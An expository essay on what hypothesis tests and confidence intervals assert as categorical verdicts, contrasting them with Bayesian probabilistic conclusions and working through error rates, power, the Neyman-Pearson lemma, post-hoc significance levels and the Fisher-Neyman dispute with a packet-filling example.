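# Hypothesis tests and confidence intervals as categorical conclusions: what they assert, and when their verdicts can be combined

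## The two kinds of uncertain conclusion

A hypothesis test is a procedure for deciding from data whether to reject a statement about the world. A confidence interval is a pair of limits computed from data to locate an unknown quantity. Both belong to classical statistics, which Ronald Fisher, Jerzy Neyman, Egon Pearson and others developed in the first half of the twentieth century. A test ends in a plain statement such as "the drug has an effect", and a confidence interval in one such as "the average lies between 4.1 and 4.9". Either statement may be false, and neither comes with a probability of being true. Instead, the statistician gives an error rate, which is how often the procedure would reach a false conclusion over repeated use.

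A statement of this sort is a categorical conclusion, or verdict. The person who draws it asserts it outright, although it may be wrong and she may later withdraw it. Other statistical methods produce a probabilistic conclusion, which assigns a probability to a hypothesis, as in "the probability that this patient carries the virus is 0.87". The difference matters in practice, especially when someone wants to combine several conclusions.

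### Hypotheses, samples and parameters

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistics* (2014) introduces the basic terms with an example that goes back to Fisher. A student claims she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first. A researcher prepares five cups, tosses a fair coin to decide the order for each one, and asks her to identify it. She names all five correctly.

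Her five answers are the sample, the data the researcher obtained. A statistical hypothesis is a general statement that gives a probability for every sample the study could have produced. "She is guessing" is a statistical hypothesis, because if she is guessing, each answer has a probability of 1/2 of being right, and five right answers in a row have a probability of 1/32, or about 3%. "She has a 3/4 chance of being right on each cup" is a rival hypothesis. The two differ only in her chance of naming the order correctly, which is a parameter. A parameter is a number with a fixed but unknown value, and the sample is the evidence about that value.

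Since 3% is small, the researcher may reject the hypothesis that the student is guessing. By convention, researchers usually reject a hypothesis when the data fall in a region of outcomes whose total probability under that hypothesis is at most 5%.

### Probability as frequency and as belief

The mathematics of probability leaves open what a probability is. On the frequency reading, it is the proportion of times something happens in a long series of similar cases. A coin has a probability of one half of landing heads if it lands heads half the time. On the belief reading, a probability is a person's degree of belief, often measured by the price at which she would buy or sell a bet that pays one unit if the event happens. In their 1999 paper *Choosing Among Interpretations of Probability*, Kyburg and Teng (2013) also list a logical reading, on which a probability is the degree to which a body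 of evidence supports a statement.

Classical statistics mostly relies on frequencies, which is why it doesn't assign probabilities to its conclusions. If researchers gave the five-cup test to many students and rejected guessing whenever a student got every cup right, they would wrongly credit about 3% of the guessing students with a special talent. That 3% is a frequency among guessing students, not the probability that this particular student is guessing. She is either guessing or not, so the hypothesis that she is guessing has no frequency of being true.

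Bayesian statistics relies on the belief reading, under which a hypothesis can have a probability. It starts from a prior probability, which is the probability of the hypothesis before the data, and uses the data to compute a posterior probability. In the encyclopedia's illustration, the prior probability is 1/3 that the student has talent and 2/3 that she is guessing. The probability of five right answers is about 0.237 if she has talent, meaning a 3/4 chance of being right on each cup, and about 0.031 if she is guessing. Multiplying each by its prior gives 0.079 and 0.021, so the posterior probability of talent is 0.079 out of 0.100, or about 0.79.

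The same five answers therefore support two different conclusions. One researcher concludes that the student is not guessing, and adds that her rule is wrong about 3% of the time when a student is guessing. Another concludes that the probability of talent is 0.79. Only the second researcher needed a prior probability.

### Arguing to a probability and arguing to a verdict

Carl Hempel's *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation* (1962) examines how scientists explain events by laws that hold only for a certain proportion of cases. Hempel, a philosopher of science, noticed that people reason from such laws in two ways. If the six faces of a die are equally probable and separate throws are independent, it follows mathematically that the probability of two aces in a row is 1/36. Or suppose that almost all streptococcus infections clear up quickly with penicillin, and that John Jones,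 who has such an infection, received penicillin. Someone may conclude that Jones will recover quickly, but both premises could be true and Jones could still be ill a month later.

It is tempting to repair the argument about Jones by weakening its conclusion to "Jones is almost certain to recover". Hempel argued that this misplaces the "almost certain". Jones also belongs to many other groups, and one can describe a group that includes him and in which almost nobody recovers quickly. The same style of argument, again from true premises, then yields "Jones is almost certain not to recover". The two conclusions look contradictory. The contradiction goes away once near-certainty is understood as a relation between a conclusion and a particular set of premises, since the two arguments start from different premises. (Hempel added that a person who has to choose between them should use all the relevant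 evidence she has.)

Kyburg (2013), in *Uncertain Inferences and Uncertain Conclusions*, which dates from 1996, turned Hempel's distinction into two general forms of argument. On his account, uncertainty can enter an argument through its premises, its procedure of inference or its conclusion. In Schema I, at least one premise expresses uncertainty, the steps are deductive, and the conclusion is a statement of probability. In Schema II, the premises may also express uncertainty, but the conclusion contains no probability. Instead, Kyburg writes a number beside the line between the premises and the conclusion to qualify the step from one to the other. We can call the first form arguing to a probability and the second arguing to a verdict.

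#### The virus test

Kyburg illustrates arguing to a probability with urns and coloured balls, and notes that a medical test has the same structure. In a pool of patients, 60% carry a virus. A test is positive for 90% of carriers and 20% of non-carriers. A doctor picks a patient from the pool, and the patient tests positive.

Imagine 1,000 such patients. Of the 600 carriers, 540 test positive. Of the 400 non-carriers, 80 test positive. That makes 620 positive results, of which 540 belong to carriers:

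$$P(\text{carrier} \mid \text{positive}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.9}{0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.54}{0.62} \approx 0.87$$

The doctor does not know whether the patient is a carrier, but the reasoning itself is certain. Anyone who accepts the three percentages and the positive result but denies that the probability is 0.87 has made a mistake in arithmetic. If the conclusion is wrong, one of the premises is wrong too. Kyburg says the same of other ways of measuring uncertainty. If the probability of rain tomorrow is between 0.2 and 0.3, and rain always wets the ground, then the probability of wet ground is between 0.2 and 1. The range is wide because the ground may get wet in other ways, but it follows strictly from the premises.

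Kyburg deliberately leaves one step aside. The percentages describe a pool of patients, and the doctor applies them to one person. She has to decide that this pool is the right comparison group for him, and the calculation does not settle that.

Kyburg and Teng (2001) illustrate the contrast in *Statistical Inference* with a coin. From the premise that the coin is fair, a person may infer that roughly half of the next thousand tosses will be heads, which is an uncertain inference because the conclusion might turn out false even if the premise is true. If she infers instead that it is highly probable that roughly half will be heads, she is making a deduction, since this conclusion follows from the premise with certainty. Kyburg had already made the general point in *Probabilistic and Non-Monotonic Inference* (1988), where he described Bayesian updating as strictly deductive.

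#### The picnic

Kyburg illustrates arguing to a verdict with a picnic. The probability of rain is 0.95, and the background knowledge is, in effect, that rain would ruin the day. The conclusion is that the picnic will be a disaster, with no "probably" in it. The 0.95 applies to the inference, as the argument's minimum degree of force.

The sun may still shine. According to Kyburg, a person who draws this conclusion has stopped taking the alternative seriously for the time being, and would not bet on it. A newer weather report might still lead her to the opposite conclusion. Logicians call this kind of reasoning non-monotonic because adding a premise can remove a conclusion, which never happens in ordinary deduction.

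A probability calculated from given evidence never has to be withdrawn because new evidence arrives. Suppose the patient in the virus example takes a second, independent test of the same kind, and it comes back negative. The probability that he is a carrier, given both results, is about 0.46, but the probability given the first result alone is still 0.87. A doctor who had concluded after the first test that the patient was a carrier would now have to withdraw that conclusion.

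If the patient turns out to be healthy, the colleague was wrong, but the doctor who said 0.87 was not, because a probability of 0.87 allows for that outcome. Kyburg and Teng point out that the truth or falsity of a single statement cannot confirm or refute the probability that someone gave it. This makes the probabilistic conclusion harder to check.

### Where tests and confidence intervals belong

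Kyburg groups hypothesis tests and confidence intervals with the picnic example. In the tea experiment, the premises are that the student gave five correct answers and that a fair coin settled the order of pouring. The conclusion, that the student is not guessing, could be false even if both premises are true. The 3% attached to the argument describes the rule the researcher followed. A confidence interval has the same structure. Kyburg and Teng describe its user as accepting that a long-run frequency lies between two bounds, while the Bayesian accepts no hypothesis and reports only how probable each one is.

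A classical test also could not be an argument to a probability, because it has no premise about how probable the hypothesis was beforehand. The doctor could deduce 0.87 only because she knew that 60% of the pool were carriers. Without some figure for how common tea-tasting talent is, or how strongly someone believed in it beforehand, we cannot use the five answers to calculate the probability that the student has it.

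The tea experiment is not exactly like the picnic argument, however. The 0.95 in the picnic argument is the probability of the event that spoils the picnic, so the conclusion is highly probable given the premises. The 3% in the tea experiment is instead the frequency of wrong rejections among students who are guessing. Kyburg allows for both cases when he says that a method of inference may be justified because it frequently yields the truth or because it rarely falls into error. Statisticians disagree about whether to call the result of a test an inference, and Neyman preferred to treat a test as a rule of behaviour.

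Kyburg and Teng tested whether a person can act sensibly on a verdict that comes without a probability. They had computer players bet on tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. Before each toss, the program posted a random price for a ticket that paid $1 on heads. The Bayesian player used a single probability of heads, which it updated after each toss. The other player accepted a 90% confidence interval for the chance of heads and bet only when the price fell outside that interval. With betting limited to half the tosses, the Bayesian player earned about 29 cents per permitted bet over 3 tosses, against 7 for the interval player. Over 20 tosses, the interval player earned more, with 39 cents against 32.

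The result depends a good deal on the rules. The interval player could wait for a favourable price, while the Bayesian player had to bet on the last tosses whatever the price. When both could bet on all 20 tosses, the Bayesian player won by 30 cents to 21. The interval player made money in every reported setting without assigning a probability to any hypothesis about the coin, but the experiment does not establish that verdicts are the better guide.

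### The trouble with "and"

Kyburg names two disadvantages of arguing to a verdict. The first is that the premises can be true and the conclusion false. The second is that a person may have a good enough argument for each of two statements without having a good enough argument for both together.

His example concerns a Frisbee team that is thinking of inviting John. Very few people who are both shorter than six feet and heavier than 250 pounds are athletic. A measuring rod indicates that John is shorter than six feet, and a scale indicates that he is heavier than 250 pounds. Suppose the team accepts only what is at least 95% probable, and each of these facts is exactly 95% probable given the readings. The argument against inviting John depends on both facts. If the errors of the two instruments are independent, the probability that both are true is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. The team can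 therefore accept that John is short and can accept that he is heavy, but it cannot accept that he is both.

The loss grows with more statements, and Hempel showed that it can be total. The evidence can make each statement in a set as probable as one likes, short of certainty, and yet make it impossible for all of them to be true. The best-known case is the lottery paradox.

A person who argues only to probabilities avoids this difficulty. She can work out the probability that John is both short and heavy without first asserting either, but the calculation is much longer. Kyburg observes that if a conclusion rests on *k* uncertain pieces of data, its probability is a sum of 2<sup>*k*</sup> terms, so ten instrument readings already require 1,024 of them. Scientists who use tests and confidence intervals have mostly avoided this calculation by reporting separate verdicts, which readers then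 combine. In 1996 Kyburg wrote that no generally agreed solution to the problem existed. For tests and intervals, the problem is to determine which combinations of verdicts a person may assert when each comes from a procedure with a known error rate, and how often she will be wrong if she does.

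## Setting up a test and reaching a verdict

A researcher who runs a test chooses a model, a null hypothesis, an alternative, a significance level, a sample size and a rejection region before she sees any data. The data then determine the verdict. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson worked out the reasons for this procedure. In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), they gave up on learning from a test whether a particular hypothesis is true, and looked instead for rules that would keep people who followed them from being wrong too often.

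Suppose a machine fills packets that should weigh 500 g on average. The factory's manager suspects it has started to overfill them, which would cost the factory money. She plans to weigh a sample of packets and then decide whether to stop and reset the machine.

### The model

A model is a set of assumptions from which a researcher can calculate the probability of every possible sample. The manager assumes that the packets' weights are independent and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an unknown mean. She knows from long experience that their standard deviation, which measures their spread around the mean, is 10 g.

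The average weight of several packets varies less than the weight of a single packet. For *n* packets, the standard deviation of the average, called the standard error, is 10/√*n* grams, which is 2 grams for 25 packets.

If the model is wrong, the error rates that follow from it are wrong too. Neyman (1957), in *The Use of the Concept of Power in Agricultural Experimentation*, described a trial of a monthly contraceptive pill in which the researchers wanted to know whether the pill's effect built up over time. The conception rate can fall from month to month even if the effect does not build up, because the more fertile women tend to conceive and leave the trial first. Suppose that half of the women have a 1/4 chance of conceiving in any month, that the other half have a 3/4 chance, and that these chances never change. Of 200 women, about 100 conceive in the first month and leave the trial.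 The remaining 100 are 75 women from the less fertile half and 25 from the more fertile half, and about 37.5 of them conceive in the second month. The rate falls from 50% to 37.5%. A test whose model gives every woman the same chance would therefore reject the true null hypothesis of no cumulative effect too often.

### The null hypothesis and the alternative

The manager's null hypothesis is that the mean is 500 g. Her alternative is that it is 505 g, because 5 g is the smallest amount of overfilling she thinks would justify a reset.

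Both hypotheses are simple, meaning that each fixes the probability of every possible sample. "The machine is overfilling" is composite because it covers many possible means, such as 501 g and 510 g. In Neyman's example, "the coin is fair" is simple, while "the coin is biased" is composite because the chance of heads could be any number other than one half.

Fisher's tests did not require an explicit alternative, and he and Neyman argued about this in the 1930s. According to Neyman (1977), in *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics*, we cannot say definitively which test of a hypothesis is best until we specify an alternative. The packet example will show why.

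### Two kinds of error and the significance level

The manager can make two kinds of error. If she rejects the null hypothesis when it is true, she makes a type I error, or error of the first kind, and stops a machine that was working properly. If she fails to reject it when the alternative is true, she makes a type II error, or error of the second kind, and lets an overfilling machine keep running.

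Neyman and Pearson compared the problem to Laplace's question of how many judges should have to vote for a conviction. Whether it is worse to convict an innocent man or acquit a guilty one depends on the punishment, the danger to the community and people's ethical views. They wrote that mathematics can show how to control the two risks, but the investigator has to decide how to balance them.

Their solution treats the two errors differently. The researcher first sets a limit, called the significance level or α, on the probability of an error of the first kind. The manager sets it at 0.05. Among the tests within this limit, the researcher then looks for the one with the greatest power, which is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when a stated alternative is true. If a test has a power of 0.80 against 505 g, it leads to an error of the second kind in 20% of cases when the mean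 is 505 g.

The level describes what happens over many tests, which need not be alike. Neyman complained in 1977 of often hearing scientists say that an error rate has meaning only if someone tests the same hypothesis against the same alternative many times. He asked his readers to imagine a long series of tests in astronomy, highway traffic, radiation biology and other fields, each with its own level. Among the true null hypotheses in such a series, the proportion that researchers reject will be close to the average of the levels they chose.

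### The sample size

The manager intends to reject the null hypothesis if the average weight is above some cut-off *c*. She wants this to happen 5% of the time if the mean is 500 g, and 80% of the time if it is 505 g. A normal variable lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above its mean 5% of the time, and it lies above a point 0.842 standard deviations below its mean 80% of the time. The cut-off therefore has to satisfy two equations:

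$$c = 500 + 1.645 \times \frac{10}{\sqrt{n}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad c = 505 - 0.842 \times \frac{10}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Setting the right-hand sides equal gives √*n* ≈ 4.97 and *n* ≈ 24.7, so she needs 25 packets. With a standard error of 2 g, the cut-off is 500 + 1.645 × 2 = 503.29 g. The power against 505 g is about 0.80.

With the same 25 packets, a stricter level of 0.01 would raise the cut-off to 504.65 g and reduce the power against 505 g to about 0.57. She would have to weigh more packets to lower one error rate without raising the other.

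In his 1957 address, Neyman criticised experimenters who chose the level and the number of trials without calculating the power. He examined the advice to use 15 trials and a level of 0.01, on the grounds that 0.05 is too lenient. His example was a treatment that either succeeds or fails, with the null hypothesis that it succeeds no more than half the time. The experimenter would need at least 12 successes in 15 trials to reject this hypothesis. Her chance of doing so is 9% if the treatment really succeeds 60% of the time, and about 30% if it succeeds 70% of the time. With 40 trials and a level close to 0.05, the chance for the 70% treatment is about 81%. Neyman thought that if experimenters knew how small their chances were, they would abandon many experiments and make the others larger.

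The tea experiment has the same weakness. A student with a 3/4 chance of being right on each cup names all five correctly only about 24% of the time, so the test would miss about three in four such students.

### The rejection region

The rejection region is the set of samples that lead to rejection. The manager's region contains every sample with an average above 503.29 g, but many other regions also have a level of 0.05. She could instead reject whenever the average is below 496.71 g. She could even reject whenever it is between 499.87 g and 500.13 g, since an average that close to 500 g occurs only 5% of the time when the mean is 500 g. Nobody would use this last rule, even though it has the same level as the manager's.

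The two tests differ in power. If the mean is 505 g, the average is above 503.29 g about 80% of the time and between 499.87 g and 500.13 g about 0.2% of the time. The narrow band therefore leads to rejection more often when the null hypothesis is true than when the alternative is. Mayo (2018), in *Statistical Tests and Scientific Inference*, recounts that in 1931 Neyman came across this defect in a test he and Pearson had invented.

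#### The Neyman-Pearson lemma

When both hypotheses are simple, the Neyman-Pearson lemma identifies the rejection region with the greatest power. Let *f*₀(*x*) be the probability of a sample *x* under the null hypothesis and *f*₁(*x*) its probability under the alternative. (For continuous quantities such as weights, these are probability densities.) The likelihood ratio, *f*₁(*x*)/*f*₀(*x*), measures how much more probable the sample is under the alternative than under the null hypothesis. The most powerful test at level α rejects when this ratio is at least *k*, where *k* is the number that gives the region a probability of exactly α under the null hypothesis.

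For the proof, call this region *R*, and let *S* be any other region whose probability under the null hypothesis is at most α. Let *A* be the set of samples in *R* but not *S*, and *B* the set of samples in *S* but not *R*. Write *P*₀ and *P*₁ for probabilities under the null hypothesis and the alternative.

*R* has a probability of α under the null hypothesis and *S* has at most α, so *P*₀(*A*) ≥ *P*₀(*B*). Every sample in *A* has a likelihood ratio of at least *k*, and every sample in *B* has a ratio below *k*. Hence

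$$P_1(A) \;\ge\; k\,P_0(A) \;\ge\; k\,P_0(B) \;\ge\; P_1(B)$$

Adding back the samples that the regions share gives *P*₁(*R*) ≥ *P*₁(*S*), so no rival region has more power than *R*.

Each sample that the researcher adds to the rejection region uses up some of the 5% and adds some power. The likelihood ratio is the power gained per unit of the 5% used, so she should start with the samples that have the highest ratios and continue until the 5% runs out.

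For the 25 packets, the likelihood ratio depends only on the average weight x̄:

$$\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)} = e^{1.25\,(\bar{x} - 502.5)}$$

The 1.25 is the number of packets times the 5 g difference, divided by the square of the standard deviation (25 × 5/100), and 502.5 g is halfway between the two means. The ratio rises with the average, so the samples with the highest ratios are those with the highest averages, and the best region is every average above a cut-off, which is the manager's rule. At an average of 503.29 g, the ratio is about 2.7.

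If the manager had chosen 502 g or 510 g as her alternative, the number 1.25 and the midpoint would change, but the ratio would still rise with the average. The region above 503.29 g is therefore the most powerful at this level against every mean above 500 g, and statisticians call such a test uniformly most powerful. Neyman and Pearson used this case, a normal mean with a known standard deviation, as their first example. If the manager also worried about underfilling, the best region against a mean of 495 g would be the averages below 496.71 g, so no single region would be best against means both above and below 500 g.

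### The data and the verdict

The manager weighs 25 packets and finds an average of 504 g. This is above 503.29 g, so she rejects the null hypothesis and concludes that the machine is overfilling. She can add that her rule leads to a false alarm in 5% of the cases in which the machine is working properly.

She can also report a p-value, the smallest significance level at which her data would have led to rejection. An average of 504 g is two standard errors above 500 g, and a normal variable lies at least that far above its mean about 2.3% of the time, so the p-value is about 0.023. Rejecting when the p-value is at most 0.05 is the same rule as rejecting when the average is at least 503.29 g.

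The p-value can be far below the significance level. In a fifteen-cup version of the tea experiment from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the researcher sets the level at 2% and rejects the hypothesis that the student is guessing if she gets at least twelve cups right. If she gets fourteen right, the p-value is about 0.05%.

Greenland (2023), in *Divergence vs. Decision P-values*, points out that people use the term "p-value" in two senses. One is the sense above, a by-product of a decision rule. The older sense is a measure of how well the data fit a hypothesis, with low values for a poor fit. The two numbers agree in simple problems such as the packet test but can differ in others. Greenland recommends the older sense for anyone who wants to summarise evidence rather than follow a decision rule.

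### Treating the p-value as the error rate

The manager's rule has an error rate of 5% because she would have rejected at any p-value up to 0.05. Finding a p-value of 0.023 does not lower that rate to 2.3%.

If she tests 1,000 machines that are all working properly, about 50 will produce a p-value of 0.05 or less, and she will stop all of those. If she reports each of their p-values as an error rate, the figures will range from almost zero to 0.05, and about half will be below 0.025. Someone who reads "error rate 0.023" would expect about 23 false alarms per 1,000 working machines, but her procedure produces about 50.

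*On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing* (Chugg, Lardy and colleagues, 2025) describes an epidemiologist who mistakenly uses the p-value she observes as her significance level. She rejects at level 0.01 if the p-value is 0.01 and at level 0.05 if it is 0.05. If she would do this for every p-value up to 0.10, her true error rate is 0.10.

The same problem arises when a field has several customary levels. Neyman noted in 1977 that researchers called a result "significant" if they could reject at 0.05 and "highly significant" if they could reject at 0.01. Hemerik and Koning (2024), in *Choosing alpha post hoc*, argue that researchers in such a field are likely to choose the level after seeing the p-value, and that this often invalidates the test. Suppose the manager uses 0.01 whenever the p-value is at most 0.01, and 0.05 otherwise. About 10 of the 1,000 properly working machines will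 get the level 0.01, and she will stop all of them, so the false alarm rate among these machines is 100% rather than 1%.

Koning (2023), in *Post-hoc $\alpha$ Hypothesis Testing and the Post-hoc $p$-value*, measures the distortion by dividing the true error rate by the stated level. A sound procedure should keep this ratio at or below 1 on average, however the researcher chooses the level. In the packet example, the ratio is 1 for a test with a fixed level of 0.05. With two levels, the ratio is 100 for 1% of the properly working machines (a true rate of 1 divided by 0.01). It is about 0.8 for the other 99%, because the manager stops about 4% of them at a stated level of 0.05. The average is 1.8. Koning adds that outsiders usually cannot check whether a researcher chose the level before or after seeing the data.

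The manager may still report the p-value of 0.023 as a description of how well the data fit the null hypothesis, as long as she gives 0.05 as the error rate of her rule. The fixed level is awkward, though, because she must treat an average of 503.3 g exactly as she would treat one of 510 g. In an example from Chugg and colleagues, a funder wants to invest more in a drug if the risk that it doesn't work is lower. The trial had a level of 0.05 and a p-value below 0.001, but the company can guarantee only the 5% error rate. Chugg and colleagues would let researchers choose the level after seeing the data by using e-values, which are non-negative measures of evidence that average at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. Such tests control the expected loss from false rejections instead of their probability.

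### When the test does not reject

Suppose the average had been 502 g instead. This is below the cut-off and the p-value is 0.16, so the manager does not reject the null hypothesis. Many textbooks would say that she accepts it, although Neyman used "accept" only as shorthand for not rejecting. Does she have good grounds for asserting that the mean is 500 g?

The power of the test gives the answer. It depends on the true mean:

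| True mean | Probability of rejecting | Probability of not rejecting |
|---|---|---|
| 500 g | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 501 g | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| 502 g | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| 503 g | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 504 g | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 505 g | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 506 g | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 507 g | 0.97 | 0.03 |

If the true mean were 501 g, the manager would fail to reject about 87% of the time, almost as often as if it were 500 g. Failing to reject therefore hardly helps her tell these two means apart. Greenland makes the same point about p-values. A large p-value means that the data provide little evidence against the hypothesis, but it is not by itself evidence for it.

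Neyman found that researchers reporting agricultural trials often tested whether two treatments interacted, meaning that the effect of one depended on the presence of the other. If they found no significant interaction, they mistakenly treated it as absent and averaged the effects. Neyman calculated that the probability of detecting an interaction large enough to cause a serious error was often only about one half. He proposed that a decision in favour of the null hypothesis is justified in the same sense as a rejection only if the test had a high probability, say 0.95 or more, of detecting an appreciable departure from it.

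The packet test has a power of 0.95 against a mean of about 506.6 g. By Neyman's standard, a manager who fails to reject may act as if the machine is not overfilling by 6.6 g or more. If she considers 1 g of overfilling appreciable, she would need to weigh 1,083 packets to reach the same power.

Mayo refines this by using the observed average as well as the cut-off. Her example is a water plant whose discharge should average no more than 150 degrees. The standard error is 1 degree, the cut-off is 152, and the observed average is 151, so the inspectors do not reject. Mayo then calculates the probability of an average above 151 for different true means. If the true mean were 153, the probability would be about 97%, so the data are a good indication that the mean is at most 153. If the true mean were 150, it would be only 16%, so the data are a poor indication that the water is within the limit.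 In the packet test, an average of 502 g is also one standard error above the null value, so it is a good indication that the mean is at most 506 g but a poor one that it is at most 500 g.

No sample is large enough to establish that the mean is exactly 500 g, because a mean of 500.0001 g would produce practically the same data. Such a small difference rarely matters. Neyman said that the benefit of a treatment that succeeds with probability 0.500001 is not worth thinking about. The manager can therefore make a useful assertion if she decides how much overfilling she can tolerate and then designs the test to detect anything larger.

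### Choosing which hypothesis to test

A test retains the null hypothesis when the data are weak, so the choice of null hypothesis affects the verdict. In Neyman's account, the researcher should choose as the null the hypothesis whose wrongful rejection is the more important mistake to avoid.

He illustrated this with a chemical that might cause cancer, which researchers test on mice. For the manufacturer, the worse mistake may be to declare a harmless chemical carcinogenic, so the null hypothesis is that it is not carcinogenic. For someone who will use the chemical, the worse mistake is to declare a carcinogen harmless, so the null hypothesis is that it is carcinogenic. With only a few mice, both tests have little power and neither is likely to reject. The manufacturer can then say there is no evidence of harm, and the user can say there is no evidence of safety.

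The same thing can happen with the packets. Suppose an auditor thinks that the worse mistake is to let an overfilling machine pass as sound. She tests the null hypothesis of 505 g against the alternative of 500 g, also at a level of 0.05, and rejects the null if the average is below 505 − 3.29 = 501.71 g. If the average is 504 g, the manager rejects 500 g and the auditor does not reject 505 g, so they agree that the machine needs resetting. If the average is 501 g, the auditor rejects 505 g and the manager does not reject 500 g, so they agree that it does not need resetting.

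If the average is 502 g, neither the manager nor the auditor rejects. The manager continues to treat the machine as sound and the auditor continues to treat it as faulty, although they weighed the same 25 packets and used the same model and level. This happens whenever the average is between 501.71 g and 503.29 g, which is about 15% of the time if the mean is 500 g. If both said they accepted the null hypothesis, and meant that it was true, the manager would be asserting that the mean is 500 g and the auditor that it is 505 g.

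## Saying what "reject" and "accept" commit you to

When the average is 504 g, the manager rejects the hypothesis that the mean is 500 g. Statisticians agree that her rule stops 5% of properly working machines, but they disagree about what she has done by applying it to this one. She may have decided to reset the machine, concluded that it is overfilling, or found evidence of a certain strength that it is.

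### A rule of behaviour

Neyman and Pearson opened their 1933 paper with a disagreement between two French mathematicians, Joseph Bertrand and Émile Borel. Bertrand asked whether stars that look close together form a system or only happen to lie in similar directions. Scientists usually calculated the probability that chance would place stars so close together, and treated a very low value as a sign of a system. According to Mayo (2018), in *Deconstructing the N-P versus Fisher Debates*, Bertrand objected that closeness can be measured in several ways, such as by the smallest circle around the stars or the largest angle between two of them, and that nothing settles which to use. Borel thought the method could work if the researcher chose the measure in advance, because almost any group of stars has some feature that looks remarkable afterwards.

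Neyman and Pearson agreed with Bertrand that no test can reveal whether one particular group of stars is a system. They agreed with Borel that tests can be useful, provided we treat a test as a rule of behaviour that keeps errors rare. Such a rule, they wrote, "tells us nothing as to whether in a particular case H is true".

On this reading, the manager's verdict commits her only to stopping the machine. Lehmann (1995), in *Neyman's Statistical Philosophy*, quotes a 1950 textbook in which Neyman wrote that accepting a hypothesis means only deciding on one action rather than another, and doesn't require anyone to believe the hypothesis. The manager and the auditor therefore don't contradict each other at an average of 502 g, since neither has asserted anything about the mean. The drawback is that an action is neither true nor false, so the manager cannot use it as a premise or join it to another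 conclusion with "and".

#### Neyman's analysis of the mouse experiment

In many studies, the result of a test doesn't lead to an obvious action such as resetting a machine. Neyman (1957), in *"Inductive Behavior" as a Basic Concept of Philosophy of Science*, tried to extend his view to these cases by dividing the last stage of research into three steps. The researcher thinks of hypotheses that might explain the observations. She then deduces what each hypothesis would lead her to expect and compares this with the data. Finally, she decides how to act, which may mean starting a vaccination programme or just assuming a hypothesis when she designs her next experiment. Neyman called this decision an act of will. He found reasoning only in the deductions, so he proposed replacing "inductive reasoning" with "inductive behaviour", meaning that we adjust our actions to what we observe.

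He illustrated this with an example from Fisher's own textbook, *Statistical Methods for Research Workers*. The data came from four kinds of cross between mice that differed in coat colour (black or brown) and pattern (solid or patched). Each kind produced four types of offspring. Fisher listed several things that could disturb the ratios that Mendel's laws predict, including differences in survival between the types. If differences in survival were the only disturbance, the four types would occur in the same proportions in all four kinds of cross.

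Fisher tested whether the proportions were equal using chi-square, which grows as the observed counts move away from the expected ones. It came to 21.832, which gives a p-value just below 0.01, and he concluded that the departures from equal proportions were "not fortuitous".

Neyman pointed out that this conclusion does not follow from the p-value. If the proportions really are the same in every kind of cross, a p-value below 0.01 still turns up about once in a hundred experiments. Fisher had taken a calculated risk, and would presumably plan his later experiments accordingly until new results changed his mind. (Neyman supposed that Fisher had adopted the hypothesis of unequal survival. In fact unequal survival alone would have left the proportions the same, so Fisher had found it insufficient. The slip does not affect Neyman's point about the missing step.)

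The example shows that Fisher's last step was not a deduction, but Fisher had not claimed that it was. Neyman could call it an act of will because he reserved "reasoning" for the kind of argument that proves theorems. Someone who allows uncertain inference, as Kyburg does, can describe the same step as an argument that ends in a verdict.

Neyman had a similar complaint about the way Fisher accepted hypotheses. Fisher tested whether the ratio of black to red eyes was the same in 33 families of *Gammarus*, a small crustacean. He found no significant differences and wrote that effectively all the families agreed. Neyman replied that such a test can easily miss an important difference, and that if it would probably miss one, the researcher should report that the experiment was too small to justify a definite attitude. Neyman and Pearson had already written in 1933 that a researcher who does not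 reject a hypothesis may accept it or remain in doubt.

#### Action without belief

Neyman thought that people often act against their beliefs and are right to do so. When he took a pleasure trip by plane, he was convinced that the plane would not crash, but he still bought accident insurance because the consequences of a crash would be so serious. Similarly, the manager might stop a machine she believes is working properly if a reset is cheap and overfilling is expensive.

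Neyman did not always keep to this view in his own research. Lehmann cites a 1961 paper on clusters of galaxies in which Neyman and his co-authors wrote that there was "strong evidence" that some clusters were unstable, and put the chance of error in asserting this at less than one in a hundred. Lehmann concluded that Neyman went too far in denying that a test has any bearing on what we know. In *Tests of Statistical Hypotheses and Their Use in Studies of Natural Phenomena*, Neyman (1976) wrote of a later study of home ownership that the analyses had led him and his colleagues to "conclude" or "decide" that they could reject the hypotheses, as if the two words were interchangeable.

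### Fisher's claim that tests support inference

Fisher (1932), in *Referee's report by Ronald Aylmer Fisher*, at first welcomed the new theory, recommending the 1933 paper for publication and calling it a considerable advance. He and Neyman fell out in 1935, after Neyman proposed a different way to analyse one of Fisher's experimental designs.

Fisher (1935), in *The Logic of Inductive Inference*, argued that we can reason rigorously from a sample to the population it came from, even though the conclusion is uncertain, if we state exactly how uncertain it is. He did not think this statement always had to be a probability. Probabilities suit arguments from a known population to its samples. For the opposite direction, at least when the aim is to estimate a parameter, he proposed likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data considered as a function of the unknown parameter.

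In the packet example, the observed average is 504 g, so a true mean of 504 g has the highest likelihood. If we set that likelihood at 1, a mean of 505 g has a likelihood of 0.88 and a mean of 500 g has a likelihood of 0.14. Fisher regarded likelihood as a measure of rational belief, so on his view the manager has good reason to prefer 505 g to 500 g as this particular machine's true mean, even if she has no power to stop the machine.

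Twenty years later, Fisher (1955), in *Statistical Methods and Scientific Induction*, attacked the attempt to reinterpret significance tests as acceptance procedures, which factories use to decide whether to take a batch of goods. Mayo (1992), in *Did Pearson Reject the Neyman-Pearson Philosophy of Statistics?*, quotes Fisher comparing this view to that of Russians who expected pure science to serve a five-year plan, and complaining that Americans confused drawing correct conclusions with speeding up production or saving money. She also quotes Kyburg's 1971 remark that accepting a statistical hypothesis is often just a roundabout way of saying how much Mr. Doe should offer for a bag of bolts.

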